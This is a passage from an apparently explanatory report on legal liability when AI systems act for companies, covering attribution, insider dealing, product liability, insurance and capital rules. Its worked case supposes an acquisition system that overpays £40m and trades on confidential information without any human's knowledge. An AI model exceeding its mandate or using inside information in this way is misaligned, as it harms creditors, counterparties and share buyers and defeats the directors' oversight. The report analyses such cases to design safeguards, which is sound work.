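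Raising the standard may also make directors over-cautious, for the same reason that supervisors tend to block too much. Suppose a system would earn a company £2m a year with a 1% annual chance of losing £35m. The expected loss is £350,000 a year, so using the system makes sense for the company. A director who gets no share of the £2m and could lose all their savings in the bad year may still vote against it. Other directors may use AI privately and keep no record, the "shadow" use that Justice Lee and Bell warn about.

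A legislature can limit this effect by being strict about monitoring and more lenient about deployment. Directors can control whether they read a monthly report and act on it, but not whether a well-tested system later makes a terrible purchase. If the statute lists the minimum steps, such as a spending limit, a regular recorded review and a test after each change to the system, directors will know how to avoid liability. A liquidator would also need to prove only that the directors missed a step and that taking it would have prevented the loss.

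## Treating the system's acts and intentions as the company's own

Even if the directors took proper care, a claimant or prosecutor can try to hold the company liable for what its AI system did. A company can act and think only through others, so the law has rules of *attribution*, which treat someone else's act or state of mind as the company's own. A contract claim usually requires only an act, but fraud, bribery and insider dealing also require a state of mind, such as knowledge or dishonesty, which courts have so far looked for in a human being.

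### Whose act was it?

When a company's software makes a contract, the contract usually binds the company, even if nobody there knew about it. Minnesota's statute on *Automated Transactions* lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted the uniform act behind this wording. An electronic agent is a program, not an agent in the ordinary legal sense, which requires a person.

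English judges have reached a similar result without such a statute. In a 2007 case about insurance software, the High Court held that insurers who let the software issue policies on preset criteria had undertaken to honour those policies, including ones they did not yet know about. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on that case to hold that two trading programs had made binding contracts with each other.

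The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), has published a model law on automated contracting for legislatures to adopt. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The accompanying guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not excuse breaking a legal rule.

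The model law allows other laws to restrict automated systems, so a country could adopt it and still require a director to approve major acquisitions.

UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Article 7 identifies the person behind an action, and other law determines whether that person is liable. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early Canadian ruling on a chatbot, shows why the difference matters. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada did not accept applications after travel.

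Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt, about refunds. The tribunal took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Moffatt still had to prove negligence. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. A small-claims ruling carries little weight as precedent, and a chatbot that misstates a refund policy is much simpler than a system that chooses acquisitions.

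Under these rules, the £40m purchase in the worked case and the 600 smaller commitments a day are the company's contracts. The sellers do not need to find a human who agreed to the price.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since prohibited arguments like Air Canada's. The governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the new section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

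The section expressly leaves defendants free to present:

- any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability
- evidence that another person or organisation was partly at fault.

A company could therefore still argue that a forged document caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the system's response, or that the developer should share the blame. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, notes that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. It also found no defendant who had succeeded with the prohibited argument.

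The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate then added the list of permitted defences, which largely answers this objection but also confirms that the prohibition is narrow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor users can foresee. A defendant who can no longer blame the AI can often argue instead that nobody could have predicted its behaviour, which may work just as well.

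A legislature could go further by presuming that a company foresaw the ordinary ways an authorised task can go wrong. Overpaying is an obvious risk of letting a system buy businesses, so the company in the worked case would struggle to rebut that presumption. It would have a better chance if the system had broken into a competitor's computers.

### Whose state of mind was it?

AB 316 does not supply the state of mind that some offences require. In England, fraud by false representation requires someone to act dishonestly, to know that a statement is or might be untrue or misleading, and to intend a gain or a loss. Bribing someone generally requires an intention to induce or reward improper conduct, or knowledge that accepting the payment would itself be improper. Software can send the false statement or the payment, and the law can treat that act as the company's. But if no human knew about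 it, there may be nobody whose dishonesty or intention the law can attribute to the company.

*Quoine* is a useful case on this problem, although it concerned a contract rather than a crime. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2, a trading firm, traded using its own software. The software needed a price even when the exchange listed few or no orders. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of the software, therefore set a default price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency.

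In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program, so the program lost access to outside market data. Quoine's exchange software then automatically closed two customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The judges therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted as B2C2's, since no human there knew about the trades when they happened.

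The majority considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time of programming until the contract was made. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the default price, and whether he had set out to exploit such mistakes. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

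Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what Boonen or anyone in the same position would have thought on seeing the actual circumstances. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords". B2C2 had recognised the problem as soon as it saw the trades the next morning, and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority considered it artificial to imagine a human check, because both sides had chosen to trade without one.

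#### Why the programmer's knowledge is a poor guide to AI

The majority's approach in *Quoine* depends on the software being *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. If it is, the programmer's plan can explain every trade. An AI system that selects acquisitions may give different answers to the same question, and its developer may never have heard of the company or the target. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

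The Singapore Court of Appeal also took into account anything the person running the software learned before the contract was made. That would cover a director who discovered that the system was exploiting other people's mistakes and left it running. In the worked case, however, the directors learned nothing for eight months, so they would benefit under this rule from not having looked. Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but wilful blindness means ignoring the obvious, and directors who have received no warning may only be careless.

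UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a person's state of mind from how a system was designed and put into operation. It decided to leave the question to judges, partly because legal requirements vary so much. Leaving it to judges is reasonable for a model law on contracts, but a legislature that wants to punish companies for what their AI systems do will have to answer the question itself.

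#### Could the company cancel the £40m purchase?

*Quoine* also suggests that the company in the worked case could not escape the purchase by arguing that it made a mistake. The system agreed to pay £40m and the contract price was £40m, so there was no mistake about a term. A buyer normally bears the risk of misjudging what a business is worth, even if the sellers notice the misjudgment, unless they deceived the buyer.

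UNCITRAL's optional Article 8 is more generous to the user. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Sellers who received £40m for a £5m business might well have known that. The company would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected such a price, which would be hard if it had records of earlier overpayments.

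### When a company shares a human's guilt

English criminal law traditionally used the *identification doctrine*, under which a company was guilty of an offence requiring a state of mind only if its "directing mind and will" had committed that offence. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the "directing mind and will" was in practice limited to board members. The doctrine made large companies difficult to prosecute, because the people closest to the wrongdoing often worked well below the board.

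Parliament widened the rule in December 2023 for economic crimes such as fraud, bribery and money laundering, and later for every offence. The second change, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). If a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the company is guilty too. Mondaq notes that the older doctrine is still available as an alternative.

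A senior manager is someone who, whatever their job title, plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. Prosecutors do not have to show that the company knew of the offence or stood to benefit from it, and good compliance procedures are no defence. A company could even be guilty of a fraud against itself. In May 2026, Slaughter and May reported that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version of the test, so its limits were still unclear.

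The US rule, *respondeat superior*, makes it easier to convict a company of crimes committed by its junior employees, but the employee must have intended to benefit the company.

Neither country's rule solves the problem of a decision the system makes on its own. The acquisition system in the worked case plays a significant role in the company's decisions, but it is not an individual and cannot commit an offence of which the company would also be guilty. Section 250 is more useful when a human uses the system as a tool. If a finance director gives it confidential papers so that it will trade on them, the director may be guilty of insider dealing, and the company may now be guilty as well.

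### The sale based on confidential information

In the worked case, the system sold shares using confidential information and saved the company £1m. If the shares traded on a regulated market and no human at the company knew about the information or the sale, the English offence of insider dealing under the Criminal Justice Act 1993 would apply as follows.

| Element | Worked case |
|---|---|
| Someone dealt in the shares | The company did, through its system |
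| Unpublished information would have significantly affected the price | Yes |
| An individual had the information from an inside source | No |
| That individual knew it was inside information and came from an inside source | No |

The offence requires a human insider with the necessary knowledge, and here there is none. Attributing the sale to the company does not supply one, and section 250 does not apply because no senior manager committed the offence.

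The result may be the same if one employee knew the information and another knew about the sale. For example, a lawyer might have saved a confidential report in a folder without realising that the trading system could read it, and a finance manager might have seen the sale but not the report, in which case possibly neither is guilty.

The UK's civil rules on market abuse are easier to apply. They cover companies directly, and in some circumstances they require only that a person *ought* to have known that the information was inside information. The Financial Conduct Authority could argue that the company possessed the report through its system and used it to sell. The company would reply that it cannot possess information that nobody there has read. That reply is weak if the company gave the system access to the folder, but a statute could remove the doubt.

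### Possible repairs

#### Imputing the system's information to the company

A legislature could treat a company as knowing any information that its AI system used to make a decision. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is a partial precedent, because an American appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. That approach would help when knowledge is split between employees, such as a lawyer and a finance manager, but a rule for AI would also have to count information that no employee knew.

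The objection is that a large company's files contain millions of documents that nobody has read. If the company "knew" all of them, it could commit an offence that depends on knowledge just by keeping a large archive. The statute can limit this by imputing only information that affected the decision. An investigator could check whether the confidential report did so by rerunning the decision without it, as described earlier.

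This repair suits insider dealing better than fraud, because fraud requires dishonesty and having information does not make anyone dishonest. It also needs an exception for civil claims, so that people who mislead an AI system cannot use the system's own data as a defence. Without that exception, if the sellers in the worked case sent false sales figures and a report in the system's files contradicted them, the sellers could argue that the company knew the truth and was never deceived.

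#### Failure-to-prevent offences

The UK already has offences of failing to prevent bribery, fraud and the facilitation of tax evasion. A company is guilty if an "associated person", such as an employee or agent, commits the underlying crime on its behalf, unless the company had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company's leaders knew about the crime.

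These offences still require a person to have committed a crime, and none of them covers insider dealing. A new offence could apply when a company's AI system does something that would have been a crime if a human had done it with the same information. The company would have a defence if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the act, such as keeping confidential papers away from any system that trades.

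Critics could object that this depends on an imaginary human, which the majority in *Quoine* rejected as artificial because the traders had agreed to deal through software without a final human check. The people who bought the shares in the worked case had made no such agreement with the company, and the criminal law would protect them even if they had.

A more practical objection is that companies will buy standard policies and call them reasonable procedures. The statute could require evidence that the company tested the system, for instance by planting a fake confidential report and checking whether the system traded on it. A company that had ignored its system for eight months would find this defence hard to establish. Of the three repairs, this one gives directors the clearest advance guidance on what steps will protect the company.

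#### Strict corporate penalties

The simplest solution is to penalise the company whenever its system makes a prohibited trade, regardless of what anyone knew or what precautions the company took. The penalty has to exceed the profit because regulators will miss some trades. If they detect one in four, a company that saves £1m through an unlawful sale breaks even on average when the penalty is £4m.

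This is harsh on a company that tested its system thoroughly and was deceived by an outsider. Section 250 can be just as harsh, since it can convict a company with excellent controls because of one dishonest manager, but at least that manager chose to commit a crime. A legislature could answer the objection by making the penalty civil, so that a careful company would not get a criminal conviction. It could also limit the payment to the profit plus compensation if the company reported the trade promptly. That would remove the reward for the sale without punishing honest mistakes, and companies that concealed a mistake would still pay the full £4m.

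### Who bears the penalty?

As with a fine for breaking a ban, the penalty falls on shareholders if the company is solvent and on creditors if it is insolvent. In the worked case, a £4m penalty before the disastrous purchase would cut the shareholders' £15m to £11m. After the purchase, a penalty that ranked equally with the company's other debts would raise the original creditors' shortfall from £20m to about £22m. The buyers of the shares would get nothing from either penalty unless the law gave them compensation.

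Shareholders can replace the board afterwards, but creditors of an insolvent company have no such power. A larger penalty also does little to deter a company too poor to pay it. Conviction has other consequences, including damage to the company's reputation and possible exclusion from public contracts, but these may also harm employees and investors who knew nothing of the wrongdoing.

The law firm Trowers & Hamlins argues that fines, licence withdrawals and prosecutions would all need rethinking for companies run entirely by AI, where no individual would be responsible for the company's conduct and nobody could go to prison. The company in the worked case has three human directors, but the threat of prison for insider dealing does not restrain them if they can avoid guilt by remaining ignorant.

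If the company commits a breach, the law could make its directors repay their bonuses for the period in which they failed to review the system, without pretending that they intended the breach. This would give them a reason to check what the system was doing, and the money could go to the people who bought the shares.

A penalty also does not change the system unless someone at the company acts on it. Courts should therefore be able to order the company to disconnect the system from confidential files, retest it and show the results to a regulator before the system trades again. Deferred prosecution agreements, which suspend a prosecution while a company pays a penalty and improves its controls, offer a model. Slaughter and May note that these agreements remain largely limited to economic crimes in the UK, so Parliament would have to extend them to cover every offence an AI system's conduct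 might involve.

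## Paying for the loss: developers, insurers and capital

A person or company is *judgment-proof* if they have too few assets to pay a court judgment for the harm they cause. Victims are then not fully compensated, and harm becomes more likely because owners have less reason to prevent a loss that will mostly fall on others. A legislature can seek more money from the AI system's developer, from an insurer or from the company's owners.

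### Owners with too little to lose

The standard model comes from the economist Steven Shavell. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with assets *y* who may cause harm *h*. They choose a level of precaution, *x*, measured by its cost, and more precaution lowers *p(x)*, the chance of harm. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)·h*. But nobody can lose more than they have, so the person minimises

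*x + p(x)·min(h, y)*

When *y* is smaller than *h*, they take too little care.

In the worked case, the loss is £35m and the owners have £15m at stake. Suppose a safeguard, such as an independent valuation of every target, costs £1.2m a year and cuts the annual chance of the loss from 10% to 5%.

| Owners' stake | What the safeguard saves them in an average year | Do they buy it for £1.2m? |
|---|---|---|
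| £15m | £0.75m | No |
| £25m | £1.25m | Yes |
| £35m or more | £1.75m | Yes |

The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents an average of £1.75m of losses a year. Owners with £15m at stake still decline it because creditors would receive most of the benefit, but they buy it if they have another £10m of capital at risk.

Judgment-proof owners may also use a system that they should not use at all. Suppose the acquisition system earns £2.5m a year before disaster losses. The expected loss is £3.5m without the safeguard. With it, the safeguard and the remaining risk together cost £2.95m. Both amounts exceed the system's earnings, but the owners bear only £1.5m of the expected loss, so they will run it.

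These owners have even less incentive to adopt controls that reduce the size of a loss. A spending cap that cut the possible loss from £35m to £16m would save them nothing, because they lose £15m in both cases. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* reworks Shavell's model for harms whose size depends on care, and finds that it can be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity. For a company, a less drastic option is to make the spending cap compulsory.

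*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that low assets weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. Suppose the £35m harm fell on outsiders who could sue the company. Under strict liability, the safeguard would still save the owners only £0.75m. Under negligence, if the law treated the safeguard as proper care, buying it would remove the liability altogether and save them £1.5m, so they would buy it. Negligence works this way only if a court can tell whether the company took proper care. It does not help with the £40m purchase, where the company loses its own money however careful it was.

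Shavell adds in a later paper that rules requiring assets or insurance tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers who understand the risk will pay less. Banks can similarly protect themselves by charging a risky company more interest. The case for intervening therefore rests mainly on protecting those who cannot adjust their terms, such as small suppliers and the people who bought the shares sold on confidential information.

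### Can the developer be made to pay?

Developers are attractive defendants because they know the system best, and some are very rich. The EU has just extended strict liability to them, but only for certain kinds of harm.

#### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. According to the explanatory recitals in an earlier print of the same law, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), this includes AI systems supplied through the cloud, and their providers count as manufacturers.

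A company also counts as a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's system outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Its recitals add that pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or damage to property) does not by itself trigger liability.

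The £40m purchase therefore falls outside the directive even if the company is in the EU, because the company is not a natural person and it lost money without any damage to property. A self-employed supplier with an unpaid invoice is a natural person but is not covered either, because the loss is only financial.

Some board-level decisions could still lead to a claim. For example, an AI system that controls a factory's budget might cancel a safety repair, and a machine might then injure a worker. The worker could sue the developer if the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under the directive, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence if the worker shows that the claim is plausible, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the worker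 shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

The developer also has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may remove this defence for specific categories of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, since developers will often argue that nobody knew how to find a particular fault. But a developer that still controls its software cannot escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

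#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume, under specific conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the harm.

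In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it foresaw no agreement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US vice-president had just criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris, but argues that the proposal was already in trouble. Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records.

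The proposal would have done little for the creditors in the worked case. It covered only non-contractual claims, while a company that buys an AI system normally has a contract with the supplier. It would also have made fault easier to prove, but would not have introduced liability without fault. Its withdrawal is a bigger loss to people whose harm falls outside the product liability rules, such as job applicants unlawfully rejected by a hiring system.

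#### Contracts that cap the supplier's liability

The company's own claim against the supplier depends largely on their contract. Business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's total liability, often at one year's fees. If the company paid £200,000 a year for its acquisition system, such a cap would limit its claim for a £35m loss to £200,000.

A contract cannot limit liability to an injured person under the EU directive, but this doesn't help a company with a financial loss. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability cap in a supplier's standard terms, but judges are reluctant to do so when both sides are businesses that could have negotiated or insured. The creditors have no contract with the supplier, and English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses.

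#### Should developers answer for bad acquisitions?

A legislature could make developers strictly liable for business losses as well. Developers can test a system more thoroughly than any one customer, fix a fault for everyone at once and spread the cost across their prices. But a developer does not choose the mandate, the price limit or how often anyone checks the system. If it had to refund every bad purchase, the shareholders in the worked case would get their £15m back despite eight months of neglect by the board they elected. Companies would keep the profits from risky acquisitions while the developer paid for the losses.

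It would also be hard to say which acquisitions were defective. Sensible acquisitions often fail, and the law does not make human advisers refund the price when one does.

A narrower rule avoids most of these problems. The developer would be liable, whatever the contract terms, if a control it supplied, such as a spending limit, a pause button or a log, did not work. If the directors had set a limit of £6m and the system had paid £40m anyway, the developer would owe the company its loss, but it would owe nothing if they had set no limit. Courts could apply this rule without deciding what a business was worth.

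Developers can also be unable to pay damages. The firm that adapts a general-purpose model for acquisitions may be a start-up with £2m in the bank, and the large company that built the model may know nothing about the product. A rule on developers should therefore specify which firm in the chain is responsible for each control, and require that firm to hold enough money or insurance to pay damages if the control fails.

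### Will insurers cover it?

Insurance could supply the missing money, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so insurers sometimes paid for AI losses they had not accounted for in their premiums. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to the early years of cyber insurance, when companies claimed for hacking under ordinary policies until insurers excluded it and sold separate cover.

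#### Exclusions in company policies

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

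These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which would not have covered the £40m purchase even without them, because it injured nobody and damaged no property. The exclusions would matter to the worker hurt in the factory if the employer or the developer relied on such a policy to pay.

#### Exclusions in directors' policies

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays claims against directors personally, so it is the policy most likely to help the liquidator. But the insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for D&O and professional liability policies, which removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another insurer's exclusion for claims "in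 any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI.

This wording would exclude the liquidator's claim that the directors deployed the system carelessly. Read literally, it could also exclude a claim over an ordinary merger just because one director had used a chatbot to summarise the papers. A board that bought this policy might have less protection than it realised.

Most insurers had not gone so far by May 2026. Gallagher brokers told Snape, in *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?*, that insurers had not imposed broad AI exclusions on D&O policies and that many policies still did not mention AI. They expected exclusions to come later, as they had with cyber risks. Rough Notes lists AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE alongside Berkley among insurers that have developed some kind of restriction on AI claims.

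An insurance policy that does not mention AI is not guaranteed to pay for a loss caused by AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a think-tank's finding that the insurance market is split and that such policies could lead to disputes over claims.

Insurance professionals disagree about whether D&O policies need amending for AI. In a survey of 250 of them by The D&O Diary (2026) and the insurer Allianz Commercial, 55.6% thought they did, but most of those who wrote comments considered existing policies adequate. The respondents were readers who chose to reply, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the market.

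Excluding AI claims from directors' liability insurance may make directors more careful. Shavell points out that forbidding people to buy liability insurance can have this effect, because they fear losing their own money. Directors without cover for AI claims would have more reason to read the system's monthly report. But they would also have more reason to reject a useful system or resign, and creditors would have less money to claim.

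#### Can insurers price the risk?

To price a policy, an insurer needs to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are. Lyons notes that there is little loss history for AI. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber and Health and Safety Lead D&O Concerns* reports that about 8% of US securities claims filed in 2025 were related to AI, typically because companies had overstated their AI's abilities, controlled its risks badly or failed to prepare for it. Although these are the best records available, an insurer can learn little from them about how often an autonomous system makes a bad acquisition.

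Some insurers are nevertheless selling cover specifically for AI. National Law Review mentions products from Munich Re and from the start-up Armilla, working with Lloyd's of London. Insurers can therefore price some AI risks, though perhaps not a £35m acquisition loss.

An insurer without a long loss history can still encourage a company to take precautions if it can see which ones the company takes. Suppose the law required £20m of cover for losses beyond the owners' £15m. A fair premium would be 10% of £20m, or £2m a year, without the safeguard and £1m with it. The owners would save £1m in premiums and £0.75m in their own expected losses, so they would pay £1.2m for the safeguard.

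If the insurer cannot tell whether the company uses the safeguard, it charges £2m either way. The safeguard then saves the owners only about £0.65m, less than it would without insurance, because the premium has reduced their stake to £13m. Insurance has weakened their incentive to take care, which economists call *moral hazard*. Insurers can limit it by checking that the company's bank blocks large payments, testing the system and inspecting its logs. They would find it much harder to check whether a director thinks carefully before approving a deal.

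#### Making insurance compulsory

Many places already require insurance for driving, and some for transporting hazardous waste. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the Commission included neither in its 2022 proposal. SIMOSO, the Argentine bill, would require some automated companies to insure against harm to third parties.

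Liability insurance of that kind might pay nothing in the worked case, because the purchase harmed the company itself. To cover that loss, the policy would have to pay the company or its liquidator. But an insurer that covered every bad acquisition would be guaranteeing the company's business judgment, and no sensible insurer would do that at an affordable price. The insurance requirement should be limited to events that an insurer can investigate, such as an outsider deceiving the system or the system exceeding its limits.

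Compulsory insurance gives insurers the power to decide who may use autonomous systems. If every insurer refuses cover, the requirement is in effect a ban, even though the legislature never voted for one. The statute could let companies provide a bank guarantee or extra capital instead of insurance, and require the government to review the scheme if most applicants cannot find cover.

#### One model, many losses

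Insurance works best when losses are independent. But many companies may use the same AI model, so a trick that works on one company's system may work on all of them. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could approve thousands of faulty products before anyone noticed.

Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies for £20m each, and each has a 5% chance of a claim in any year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing £200m. If the claims are independent, it will very rarely face more than 20, so £400m is nearly always enough. If all 200 companies share a weakness that sellers discover once every 20 years, the average annual cost is still £200m, but the insurer owes £4bn in the year of the discovery and may become insolvent.

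Insurers can limit how many customers they cover on any one model and charge more to cover use of the most popular ones. That would give companies a reason to use different models, though some would then use a worse one. For the largest losses, a government could act as the insurer of last resort, as the UK does for terrorism through the reinsurer Pool Re. Taxpayers would then bear the risk, so the government should charge for its guarantee and refuse it to companies without basic controls.

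### Asking the owners for more

#### Minimum capital

Minimum capital requirements are usually tiny. An English private company can start with £1, and a public one needs £50,000 of share capital. Shavell noted in 1986 that modern American statutes typically set no minimum. Sums this small would not affect anyone's decision about a £35m risk, and a company can spend its starting capital on the first day.

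A useful rule would require the company to keep its assets above its debts by a minimum amount for as long as the system can act without live human review. In the worked case, an extra £10m of capital would lead the owners to buy the safeguard, which would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%. It would also reduce the creditors' loss in a disaster from £20m to £10m. Their expected loss would therefore fall from £2m a year to £0.5m.

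Holding £10m of extra capital costs the owners £0.4m a year if they could earn 8% elsewhere and the company earns 4% on safe reserves. The safeguard costs £1.2m and prevents £1.75m of losses. That gain of £0.55m exceeds the cost of the capital, so the rule is just worth having. If the net cost of capital were 6% rather than 4%, the £10m would cost £0.6m a year and the rule would not be worth having.

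A more serious drawback is that an asset requirement excludes companies that should be allowed to take part. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has an expected loss of only $100,000. A $2m asset requirement would exclude an operator with fewer assets, even one who would gladly pay $100,000 for the risk. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement is always lower than the full possible harm. The problem is smaller for companies than for individuals because companies can raise money from investors more easily, but a small firm may still find this difficult.

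The law can help small firms by tying the capital requirement to how much the system may spend between reviews. A café whose system can spend £2,000 between reviews needs almost no extra capital. The company in the worked case could either raise £10m or accept the cap described earlier, which limits total spending between reviews to £15m. The cap would protect its existing creditors without new money. Most companies would probably choose a cap.

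Shavell's comparison of capital and insurance offers a rough guide to choosing between them. Insurance works better when insurers can observe how much care is taken, because they can then charge lower premiums for greater care. When they can't, capital may work better, since it leaves the owners' own money at risk.

Owners will look for ways around a capital rule. They could lend the company money instead of investing it, and compete with suppliers for repayment. They could also put the AI system in a thinly funded subsidiary that makes purchases for the whole group. The statute should count only money that ranks behind all other creditors' claims, and apply the rule to the group that benefits from the system's decisions.

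#### Lifting limited liability

A legislature could instead make shareholders pay the debts that the company cannot. In Shavell's model, this reduces risk to the extent that the people who pay have assets and can control what the company does. A parent company with a 60% stake can insist on a spending cap, but a pensioner with 100 shares in a listed company cannot. Suing thousands of such small shareholders would also cost more than it recovered.

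The rule should therefore apply only to shareholders with real control, such as those who hold more than 25% of the votes. Making each liable in proportion to its shares would stop one rich investor from having to pay for everyone. In the worked case, a 60% parent would owe £12m of the £20m shortfall. The law would have to hold liable whoever owned the shares on the date of the system's decision. Otherwise, the parent could sell its shares to a company with no assets before the loss became public.

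Limited liability exists mainly to encourage investment in risky but worthwhile businesses, and even this limited exception would discourage some of it. The objection is weaker if owners can keep their full protection by meeting the capital requirement or imposing the spending cap, because unlimited liability would then fall only on those who chose to let the system risk other people's money.

### What each source would pay

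The table assumes that the £35m loss has happened, that the supplier's contract caps its liability at £200,000, that the directors have £1m between them, and that any controlling shareholder can afford to pay. It leaves out legal costs and insurance premiums.

| Source of money | Creditors' shortfall |
|---|---|
| Company's existing assets only | £20m |
| Supplier pays up to its contractual cap | £19.8m |
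| Directors pay £1m, and their policy excludes AI | £19m |
| Directors pay £1m, and their policy pays another £10m | £9m |
| Company had £10m more capital | £10m |
| Parent with 60% of the shares pays its proportion | £8m |
| Insurance pays the company £20m | None |

The directors' insurance pays only if the liquidator proves that the directors were at fault, and the AI vendor pays only if it broke its contract. The extra capital is available without a lawsuit, which is a considerable advantage for a small unpaid supplier that cannot wait three years for a trial.

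A compensation fund could cover some of the remaining losses. Shavell describes American funds that pay people hurt by uninsured drivers, and the EU directive lets countries use similar schemes when a liable manufacturer is insolvent, preferably without public money. A fund for autonomous decisions could collect a levy from every company that uses them and pay employees and small suppliers first. A flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same amount, so the levy should rise with the amount of money a system can commit between human reviews.

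## Licensing companies run by AI

A legislature can permit companies run by AI as a separate category and attach conditions, much as it does with banks. To do this, it needs a licensing system that lets an official refuse an applicant or withdraw permission later. Most of the laws and bills that people describe as allowing AI-run companies provide only for registration, which records that a company exists and who is behind it.

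### Companies with no human members

The earliest proposal relied on existing law. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that anyone could put software in control of a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of company whose owners are called members. A founder creates an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement, which sets the company's internal rules and requires it to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving an LLC that has no members but can still own property and make contracts.

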